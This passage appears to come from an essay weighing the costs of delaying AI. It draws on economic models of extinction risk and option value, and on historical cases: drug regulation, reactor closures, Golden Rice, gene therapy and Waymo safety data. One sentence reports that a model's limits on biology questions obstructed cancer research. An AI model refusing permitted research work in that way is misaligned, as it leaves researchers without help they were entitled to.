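Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones tries a much lower discount rate for the case of infinite income and a risk aversion of 2. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. With longer lives, it rises from 30.4 per cent to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation also gets the extra years. The second result relies heavily on the assumption that people who refuse AI never find another way to live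 longer. Over many centuries they probably would, which would make the gain from taking the risk now much smaller.

### How much to pay for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build the AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

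The spending might not reduce the risk, though. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even so, if the planner cares only about people already alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the planner also cares about one future generation as large as today's population, optimal spending rises to 29.5 per cent of output.

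Jones doesn't know the true inputs, so he ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1 per cent of output is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). Jones compares these amounts with the roughly 4 per cent of output that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it infected. He doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

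A pause is another way to give up income for safety. If AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, a one-year delay would leave income about 1.8 per cent lower in each later year. That looks affordable beside Jones's average of 8.1 per cent, although the loss would last longer than his ten years. But it is worth accepting only if the pause makes AI safer, and it doesn't include any patients who die because of the delay. At $10 million a life, those deaths could cost far more than the lost income.

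### The value of waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value waiting. They asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a technology that nobody can withdraw.

Suppose that releasing a technology now would bring a benefit of 10 over the next decade. In the decade after that, there is an 80 per cent chance that it brings another 100 and a 20 per cent chance that it does 200 of damage. Releasing it now is worth 10 + 80 − 40 = 50 on average. If society would learn nothing by waiting ten years, it should release the technology now, because waiting would lose the first 10 and leave an average of 40.

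Now suppose that research during those ten years would show whether the technology is harmful. Society could wait for the result and release the technology only if it was safe. Waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100, or 80, which is more than releasing it now. The option value is 40, the difference between waiting with the research and waiting without it.

If people could withdraw the technology as soon as they learned it was harmful, releasing it now would be worth 90 and there would be no reason to wait. The case for waiting therefore depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a real chance of learning something, the three conditions the OECD lists in its guidance on the subject. A pause without useful research would not meet the third condition.

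The losses from waiting can still outweigh option value. The 10 that society gives up by waiting includes the deaths that the technology would have prevented in the first decade. If those deaths raised the figure above 40, immediate release would be the better choice despite the irreversible risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the 1974 paper making the same point, that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which people must still weigh against its costs. They add that anyone who ignores the chance to learn will always underestimate the case for waiting. In the opening formula, *p*, the reduction in the chance of disaster, should therefore include disasters that people would avoid because of what they learned during the delay.

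### Why a faster technology may need a slower start

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries will then be unable to give it up. The longer it goes without a disaster, the more confident people can be that there won't be one.

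In the model, the best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others as confidence in its safety grows. The main example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. If disaster strikes, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what they produce.

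Acemoglu and Lensman compare a new technology that grows by 2.6 per cent a year with one that grows by 3.8 per cent. The old technology grows by 2 per cent. Putting their numbers into their formula gives the following shares of industries that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

| Years since the start | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
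| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

The faster-growing technology should spread slightly sooner at first, because it soon outperforms the old one. After that it should spread much more slowly, reaching every industry in almost 60 years, compared with about 40 for the slower-growing one. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The second is that fast growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so missing the first few years loses a smaller share of it.

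The first reason is essential. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman repeat the example with damage that stays the same as the technology improves. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker in both cases. Faster growth also speeds adoption in industries where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of AI's dangers grow with its abilities, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. This is less clear for harms that a fairly weak chatbot can already cause, such as pupils not learning because it does their homework.

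A limitation of using these results against the delay argument is that the model counts lost output as the only harm from delay and leaves out deaths that occur while people wait. Jones's results suggest that if the technology also cured diseases, the best plan would be faster, perhaps by decades. The model also requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future. That rate is 4 per cent in the example, so the example can't cover the 10 per cent growth that Jones imagines.

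A more durable result is that unregulated companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or letting low-risk industries adopt it freely while the most dangerous ones wait. The second policy would delay a chatbot for running power stations but not one for designing kitchens. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That option is attractive for ordinary damage because it delays nothing, but a company couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction.

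### Harms that only use reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Supporters of fast release often side with Wildavsky, who favored learning by trial and error. If they are right, the case for waiting can fail. In the earlier example, if nobody can learn anything without releasing the technology, waiting is worth 40 and releasing it is worth 50.

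But society could also try the technology on a small scale. Suppose a trial one-tenth the size of a full release would bring a benefit of 1 in the first decade and reveal whether the technology is harmful. If it proved safe, society could expand it and gain 100, and if it proved harmful, society would be stuck with a tenth of the damage. On average the trial is worth 1 + 80 − 4, or 77, which is much more than a full release. So learning by doing is a reason to use the technology early, but not necessarily on a large scale.

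Fisher and Hanemann make the same distinction. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is off the coast of California. But they think research usually reveals environmental harm better than development does. Biologists can study the medical uses of wild plants, for instance, without anyone bulldozing the forest. How much a society should build to learn depends on how much it can learn from the first small step.

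AI has both kinds of harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but not how ten years of chatbots will affect children's friendships. A limited release is a sensible way to study the second kind of harm, unless the trial itself could do as much damage as a full release. In the example, such a trial would be worth only 41, less than a full release, because it would carry the whole risk for a tenth of the early benefit.

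### Hurrying through a dangerous period

All these models treat life without the new technology as fairly safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner question that assumption in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. Growth can then lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. They conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

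Suppose humanity needs 100 years to get through a dangerous stage, and each year has a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. Humanity then has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving the stage. If faster progress cuts the stage to 50 years without changing the yearly risk, the chance of survival rises to 78 per cent. But if the danger comes from new inventions, producing them twice as fast may double the yearly risk to 1 per cent, which brings the chance of survival back to 61 per cent. If faster progress more than doubles the yearly risk, the chance of survival falls below 61 per cent.

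The argument is therefore much stronger for dangers that already exist and continue every year, such as nuclear weapons and natural pandemics, than for a danger that AI companies would create by succeeding. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also makes its claim about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology equally, not about speeding up frontier AI while safety research continues at its old pace. Even in his original paper, Aschenbrenner allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research gets harder quickly.

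The claim that wealth leads to safety and Jones's case for caution both rest on the assumption that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones treats this as a reason not to risk extinction for money, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner also see it as a reason to get rich sooner, because a rich society will pay for protection. Both conclusions can be right if growth comes from something other than the technology that might kill everyone.

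Rivalry between countries is a serious problem for that mechanism. In an online discussion of the original research, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic objected that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, no matter how much their citizens consume. The United States and China are both far richer than they were fifty years ago, but their interest in weapons has not declined.

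### What decides for speed and what decides for delay

| Question | Favours speed | Favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI's main benefit? | Longer lives | More income for people who are already rich |
| How quickly does extra income lose its value? | Slowly | Quickly |
| Can people undo the harm? | Yes | No |
| How do people discover the harm? | Only through wide use | Through research, small trials or the passage of time |
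| Does the damage grow with AI's abilities? | No | Yes |
| Where does most of the danger come from? | Technologies that already exist | The new AI itself |

The first row probably matters most to the delay argument, but the economic models handle it badly. Jones's paper on growth includes longer lives but not the choice to wait, while Acemoglu and Lensman include that choice but not longer lives. Bostrom's timing model includes both, but its optimal wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

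## What delay cost in medicines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Bostrom and the economists had to guess how many people would die because of a delay. Researchers have tried to count such deaths for some older technologies. Their studies cover American drug regulation, the closure of nuclear reactors in Japan and Germany, and a genetically modified rice that most of the people it was meant for still can't get. Most of these studies conclude that restraint did more harm than it prevented, and they are the best evidence for the delay argument. But most of the restraints followed an accident, so it isn't obvious whether the losses came from too much caution or from too little caution before the accident.

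### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. It injured about 10,000 babies, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. A large share of the injured babies died soon after birth.

In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, at first because of reports of nerve damage. The company complained about the delay, but she had still not approved the drug when Grünenthal, its German manufacturer, withdrew it in November 1961. Trial samples harmed at least 17 American children, and a normal launch would probably have harmed thousands. The delay did very little harm to patients, since they could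 take other sedatives. Americans know what harm it prevented only because the drug was sold in other countries.

Congress responded in October 1962 by amending the drug laws. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Previously they could start selling after a fixed period unless the agency objected. The old law had already kept thalidomide off the market, and a test of effectiveness wouldn't have stopped it, because it worked as a sedative.

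In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the new law cost consumers. Before 1962, the number of new drugs each year had followed the size of the market for medicines. Peltzman used that relationship to predict that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared from 1963 to 1970 without the law. The actual average was 16. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, the new ones that still reached the market should have been better than those before, but he found little sign of this in their sales or in experts' ratings. He concluded that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines would have.

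The law probably didn't cause the whole fall. New drugs had been getting scarcer since about 1960, including in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove effectiveness. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The remaining factor of two, which can be attributed to American rules, is still a large effect.

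Peltzman's count also gives equal weight to a cure and to the tenth version of an antacid. It ends in 1970, before the law had made controlled trials routine, so it misses that slower benefit. Doctors today know far more about which drugs work, partly because of the law's requirement, although it also kept some drugs from earlier doctors.

### Faster reviews

Thirty years later Congress tried to speed up the FDA. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency fees, which it uses to hire reviewers, and in return it promises to decide on most new drugs within a set number of months. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimated that drugs submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about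 56,000 life-years. Philipson and colleagues call the second figure an "extreme upper bound" because it attributes every withdrawal to the act and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

On these figures, faster drug approval saved at least three times as many life-years as it lost. But the gain was converted into life-years from an amount of money that includes the drug companies' extra profits. Philipson and Sun give the gain as $18–31 billion and the largest possible safety cost as $5.6–16.6 billion. These amounts are consistent with valuing a life-year at $100,000 for the gain and at $100,000 to $300,000 for the loss. If a life-year is worth $300,000 in both cases, the gain falls to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years, and the low end barely exceeds the number lost.

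The estimate of harm may also be much too low. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The version of the study that Philipson and his co-authors published in 2008 attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, based on reports that patients and doctors had chosen to send to the FDA. Most side effects never reach the FDA this way. David Graham, a scientist at the agency, and his colleagues compared patients of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. Their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart attacks across the country. If 44 per cent of these were fatal, at least 38,700 people died. Philipson's group assumed that each victim lost 16 years of life, which would put the loss from this one drug at more than 600,000 life-years. Another FDA official objected that these were "not real deaths"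 but the output of a mathematical model.

If the 1992 act was responsible for Vioxx, Graham's estimate reverses the result. But slower reviewers might well have approved the drug on the same data. If they had approved it a year later and Merck had still withdrawn it when it actually did, the drug would have been on sale for about four years instead of five. That would have avoided roughly a fifth of the harm, or 125,000 life-years, which is less than the lowest original estimate of what the act gained. Whether faster review saved lives therefore depends heavily on a guess about what slower reviewers would have done with Vioxx.

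The act sped up the FDA mostly by paying for more staff, and it did not change the formal standards of proof. So even the favourable estimate is evidence about the harm from understaffing more than the harm from strict tests. A government that wants to check AI models before release could likewise hire enough people to do it quickly.

### How strict a trial should be

How much patients lose from a mistake depends on their disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat took this into account in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the study behind the two cancer thresholds that Tabarrok quoted. They estimated the harm of approving a useless drug and, using American statistics on death and disability, the harm of rejecting a good one. They assumed that a drug entering the trial has an even chance of working, then looked for the trial design that does the least harm on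 average.

As a simplified example, suppose a trial has enough patients to give an effective drug an 80 per cent chance of passing at the usual threshold of 2.5 per cent. The table below shows the effects of changing the threshold while keeping the number of patients the same. The last column shows how bad approving a useless drug must be, compared with rejecting an effective one, for that threshold to be the best choice.

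| Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a good drug fails | Harm of approving a useless drug, relative to rejecting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (prostate cancer) | 29% | 11 times as bad |
| 2.5% (usual standard) | 20% | 5 times as bad |
| 27.9% (pancreatic cancer) | 1% | One-tenth as bad |

Few people dying of pancreatic cancer would agree that approving a useless drug is five times as bad as rejecting an effective one. This is a reason to set different approval standards for different diseases, and it supports the argument against delay only for the worst diseases.

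The assumption that half of candidate drugs work matters a lot. If it is right, about 22 per cent of the drugs approved at the pancreatic cancer threshold would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, 72 per cent would be useless. Companies would also have less reason to run large trials if small, unconvincing ones were enough for approval.

### Reactors that closed after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan then shut down its other reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices by different amounts in different regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these differences to estimate the effect on health. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.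 The higher prices led to an estimated 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014.

Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from higher electricity prices with those from the accident itself. Projections suggest that radiation will eventually kill about 130 people, and the evacuation killed an estimated 1,232. If the rest of Japan was like the 21 cities, higher electricity prices killed more people within four years than the accident did. This conclusion appears in the 2019 abstract but not in the abstract of the version published in 2021.

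The comparison isn't quite right, because closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. The 21 cities have about 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be around 4,600 deaths in four years. To offset those deaths, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in the same four years, whereas Japan had had one in the previous 45 years.

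This makes the case against the long shutdown even stronger than Neidell and colleagues' own comparison does. The case is still open to doubt, because the government was urging people to save electricity at the time, so prices may not explain all of the fall in heating. The next accident might also have been much worse. During the crisis, an official drew up a scenario in which people might have had to leave Tokyo.

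The evacuation deaths also complicate both sides' arguments. Neidell and colleagues count them as deaths from the accident, but an evacuation is a precaution. Many of the victims were old people whom rescuers had moved out of hospitals and nursing homes, and some of them would probably have been safer staying.

Germany also reacted to Fukushima. In 2010 its government had decided to run its reactors for longer, but after the accident it closed eight of the 17 and set dates for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data to estimate which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed people.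 An earlier version of the study put these deaths at 1,100 a year, according to the industry news service World Nuclear News in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020).

Jarvis and colleagues say that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate" the danger of an accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by 2017 would have one such disaster about every 700 years. Even if the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, avoiding one disaster would cost about €2 trillion, more than ten times what Japan's government expected Fukushima to cost.

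The least certain part of the estimate is what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors. If losing them made the country build wind and solar power sooner, the phase-out did less harm than estimated. But only an enormous error about this would make the phase-out look good for public health.

### The long wait for Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a closer parallel to AI than the reactors in Japan and Germany, because the reactors were already producing electricity when they closed, while most of Golden Rice's benefits were still a forecast. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and hoped for commercial varieties by 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014),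 in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in approving it led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over a decade.

Wesseler and Zilberman also tried to explain why a government would refuse such a bargain. In their model, a government weighs the rice's known benefits against its known costs and against "perceived costs", which might include trouble with campaigners or voters. Waiting may show whether those fears are justified, so they use Arrow and Fisher's method of valuing delay. Starting from India's decision to wait, they calculate that the perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year to justify it, and they treat this figure as a sign of the opponents' power.

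The calculation can't show that the opponents caused the delay. It sets the perceived costs at whatever amount would explain why nobody was growing the rice, so it would still produce $199 million and attribute it to the opposition even if the real reason was that the rice wasn't ready.

There is good evidence that Golden Rice wasn't ready in early 2000, when Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as having become available. The forms they describe contain 1.6 to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the original was at the bottom of that range. The much richer version came in 2005, and breeders then had to transfer its new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow.

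The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that this breeding work was the main obstacle. In Philippine trials, Golden Rice had yielded less than comparable local varieties. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but trials continued elsewhere. According to *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, a news release from Stone's university, WashU, the two found little evidence that activists were to blame. Later events support their account of the timing. According to a Philippine Court of Appeals decision, the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which leads the project there, was still applying to run field trials in February 2017.

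The Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice* (2016) accuses opponents of relishing the rice's difficulties. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the rice was ready any earlier. Wesseler and Zilberman have a better reply. They argue that regulation affects research long before anyone applies for a permit. For example, regulators prefer plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that researchers use as markers, and removing those genes takes a lot of time, though Wesseler and Zilberman see no safety benefit. So the rules can be part of the reason a crop isn't ready. Answering their critics in *Golden Rice* (2016), they blame "misguided regulations" for the losses, which is easier to defend than blaming campaigners.

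The benefit is uncertain too. Wesseler and Zilberman cite an experiment in which Chinese children absorbed the beta-carotene in Golden Rice as effectively as pure beta-carotene in oil. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers couldn't show that they had obtained proper consent from all the families, although nobody showed the measurements were wrong. Other measures were also helping some children. Surveys in the Philippines found vitamin A deficiency in about 40 per cent of young children in 2003 and 15 per cent in 2008, well before farmers could plant the rice. Stone and Glover warned in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* that farmers might not want to plant it even after approval.

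So India probably lost fewer than 1.4 million life-years to caution in that decade. Nobody has a reliable lower figure, because calculating one would require knowing when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules.

### Who is stopping the rice now

It is much clearer who has stopped Golden Rice since 2024. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to issue a permit for commercial planting. The developers started planting it in seven provinces and added it to school meals, according to ANU's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026). In October 2022 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, petitioned the courts to stop it.

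The Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024 and also halted work on Bt eggplant, which is genetically modified to resist an insect pest. It changed parts of its decision that August but kept the ban on growing the two crops commercially, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The ban was still in effect in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), and ANU described the appeal as pending in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), published that June, mentions Supreme Court rulings on the two crops but gives no dates or details.

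The appeals court said there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, which refers to "cost-effective measures", but the court used it to stop a crop without considering whether doing so was cost-effective. The ruling is much closer to the strong version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks, which ignores the risks of precaution itself, such as the risk to children who might otherwise have eaten the rice.

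The restraint is also uneven. Farmers in the Philippines grow genetically modified corn on 741,000 hectares. In 2026 the government approved another modified rice, HIZ039, for planting. According to ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice*, it should supply 30 to 50 per cent of the iron and zinc that young children need. Davao Today reports that MASIPAG wants the government to suspend HIZ039 too. The group says that poverty causes malnutrition and that a new seed won't end poverty. That is largely true, but it is a weak reason to forbid the seed, because children need iron whether or not their families escape poverty.

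### Accidents cause delay too

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a rare liver disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood, but he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. On 13 September doctors injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

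Investigators found that the ammonia in Gelsinger's blood had been too high for him to take part under the trial's rules. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving similar treatment. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and investors and young scientists left the field. In 2002, doctors in France discovered that a different gene therapy had given a child leukaemia. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died.

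Supporters of caution can cite this case as evidence that haste sometimes delays a technology's benefits. Following the trial's own rules would have taken weeks or months, and ignoring them may have set gene therapy back by years. Suppose an accident has a probability *q* and would set a technology back by *D* years. Preventing it saves *q × D* years on average, so a precaution that prevents it speeds up progress if it takes less time than that. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a 15-year setback, testing that prevents it can take up to 18 months without slowing progress on average. Sparing the victims is a further benefit that this calculation leaves out.

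But the 18 years are as hard to interpret as Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate that India lost 1.4 million life-years, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. The virus in Gelsinger's trial was poorly suited to the job, and researchers needed years to find better ones whatever the public thought. James Wilson, who ran the trial, went on to discover some of the viruses that later treatments use. So the accident may have delayed the field by several years, or it may mostly have made people notice that the technique wasn't ready.

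Nuclear power gives stronger evidence that accidents cause delay, because governments changed policy so soon after them. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and closed its reactors. Germany reversed its plan to extend the life of its reactors within days of Fukushima. The evidence is weaker for the United States. High costs had already led power companies to cancel many orders for reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending the construction of new ones.

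Too little caution was also partly to blame for the Fukushima disaster. In 2008 the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far above the level the plant could withstand, but did not build new defences. A parliamentary commission later called the disaster "manmade". If a higher sea wall or waterproof generators had prevented the meltdowns, Japan would have kept its other reactors running, and the people who died in the cold might have lived. The deaths that Neidell and colleagues attributed to higher electricity prices can therefore count against the shutdown or against the careless management that led to it. Similarly, the loss of the drugs that Peltzman thought the 1962 law had prevented can count against the law or against the thalidomide disaster, without which Congress might never have passed it.

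A government that closes safe reactors after a disaster elsewhere is still responsible for that overreaction. Some industries also recover quickly, as jet airliners did within a few years of the fatal crashes of the British Comet in 1954. But people who want a technology to succeed should expect the public to react badly to accidents, as robotaxi companies have recently learned. Golden Rice is the main exception in this group, since no accident preceded the campaign against it. Being careful can reduce opposition to a technology but may not prevent it.

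### Lessons for AI, and their limits

Critics of caution tend to choose examples of technologies that turned out well. They tend to leave out cases such as thalidomide, where delay protected Americans from harm. A list that started with leaded petrol, asbestos and the Asilomar pause in genetic engineering would make restraint seem less often a mistake. Even a fair sample of past technologies would be of limited help, because it would not show which of them AI resembles.

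The harms in these cases were also bounded. Vioxx may have killed about 60,000 people, but Merck could prevent more deaths by withdrawing it. A reactor meltdown contaminates land for decades, but life continues in the rest of the country. In the opening formula, *H*, the number of people a disaster could kill, was at most a small part of one country's population. Studies of such cases can show that people overestimate ordinary risks, but they provide almost no information about a risk of killing everyone.

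These cases are much more relevant to AI systems that do one job, such as reading scans or suggesting drugs. For these systems, regulators can estimate the harm of each kind of mistake, as Isakov and her co-authors did, and allow more risk where patients have little to lose. If a system does badly, a hospital can usually stop using it. A rule that delayed every such system by two years would probably repeat some of the errors that Peltzman and Jarvis described.

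The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease. Frontier AI is harder to regulate this way, because the same model can help with a cancer study and a cyberattack. Anthropic tried something comparable with Fable 5's limits on biology questions, but they also got in the way of cancer research.

An accident with such a model could also harm useful applications more than an accident with a specialised model would. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close reactors that were not at risk from tsunamis. If a frontier model caused a disaster, governments might restrict every similar model, including those used to find new drugs.

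## Robotaxis and chatbot bans: measured effects of restricting AI

California has twice ordered a company's driverless cars off some or all of the state's roads, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. Because these AI products were already in use, researchers can estimate what people lost. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the best example for the argument that caution delays beneficial progress. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and there is now good evidence that one company's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

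### Waiting for the perfect car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared allowing companies to sell driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They modelled 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast buyers switched to driverless cars and how fast the cars improved. In the long run, waiting at best left the number of deaths about the same, and at worst led to more than half a million extra deaths.

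RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures.

| | Allow cars that are 10% safer | Wait for nearly perfect cars |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first cars, only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, account for very little of the difference. If they cover a tenth of all miles, road deaths fall by 1 per cent, or about 370 a year at the 2016 level. Later cars that are 90 per cent safer and cover 80 per cent of miles reduce deaths by 72 per cent, or more than 26,000 a year. Early sales save lives in the model mainly because they bring these safer cars to the road sooner. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars learn by driving, so a rule that keeps them off the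 road also stops them from getting safer.

RAND's researchers acknowledged that waiting would do little harm if driverless cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this was implausible. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since achieved something close to this. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. By Waymo's count, they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo had to use real roads to achieve this, but only with a few thousand cars in a handful of cities. Its record supports releasing driverless cars gradually, which is neither of the two policies that RAND compared.

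Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between them. She warned that a public backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry, even if the car involved was relatively safe. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles and said he had no influence on the work. The assumption about learning, which readers can judge for themselves, affects the result far more than her family connections could.

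### How much safer the cars are

Waymo calculated the 82 per cent figure itself from crash reports that it must file with the federal government, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault.

The figure for human drivers comes from police reports in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets, so the comparison leaves out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, and raised the figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

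The human drivers in this comparison include drunk people and people in old cars. Including them is appropriate for measuring how robotaxis change the roads as they are, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver might gain less. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. Robotaxis also travel empty between rides, when they have no occupants to injure, but crashes in which an airbag inflates, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo, were 82 per cent rarer.

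TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

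Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS counted police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, including ones that hurt nobody, so the two results needn't agree. Still, the gap is wide enough that no single percentage should be relied on too heavily. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo didn't open to the public there until 2025, so that result is probably based on few miles. Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

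Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show much about deaths. Americans drive about 87 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Because RAND's model was about deaths, Waymo's record can't directly confirm it.

### Injuries avoided per million miles

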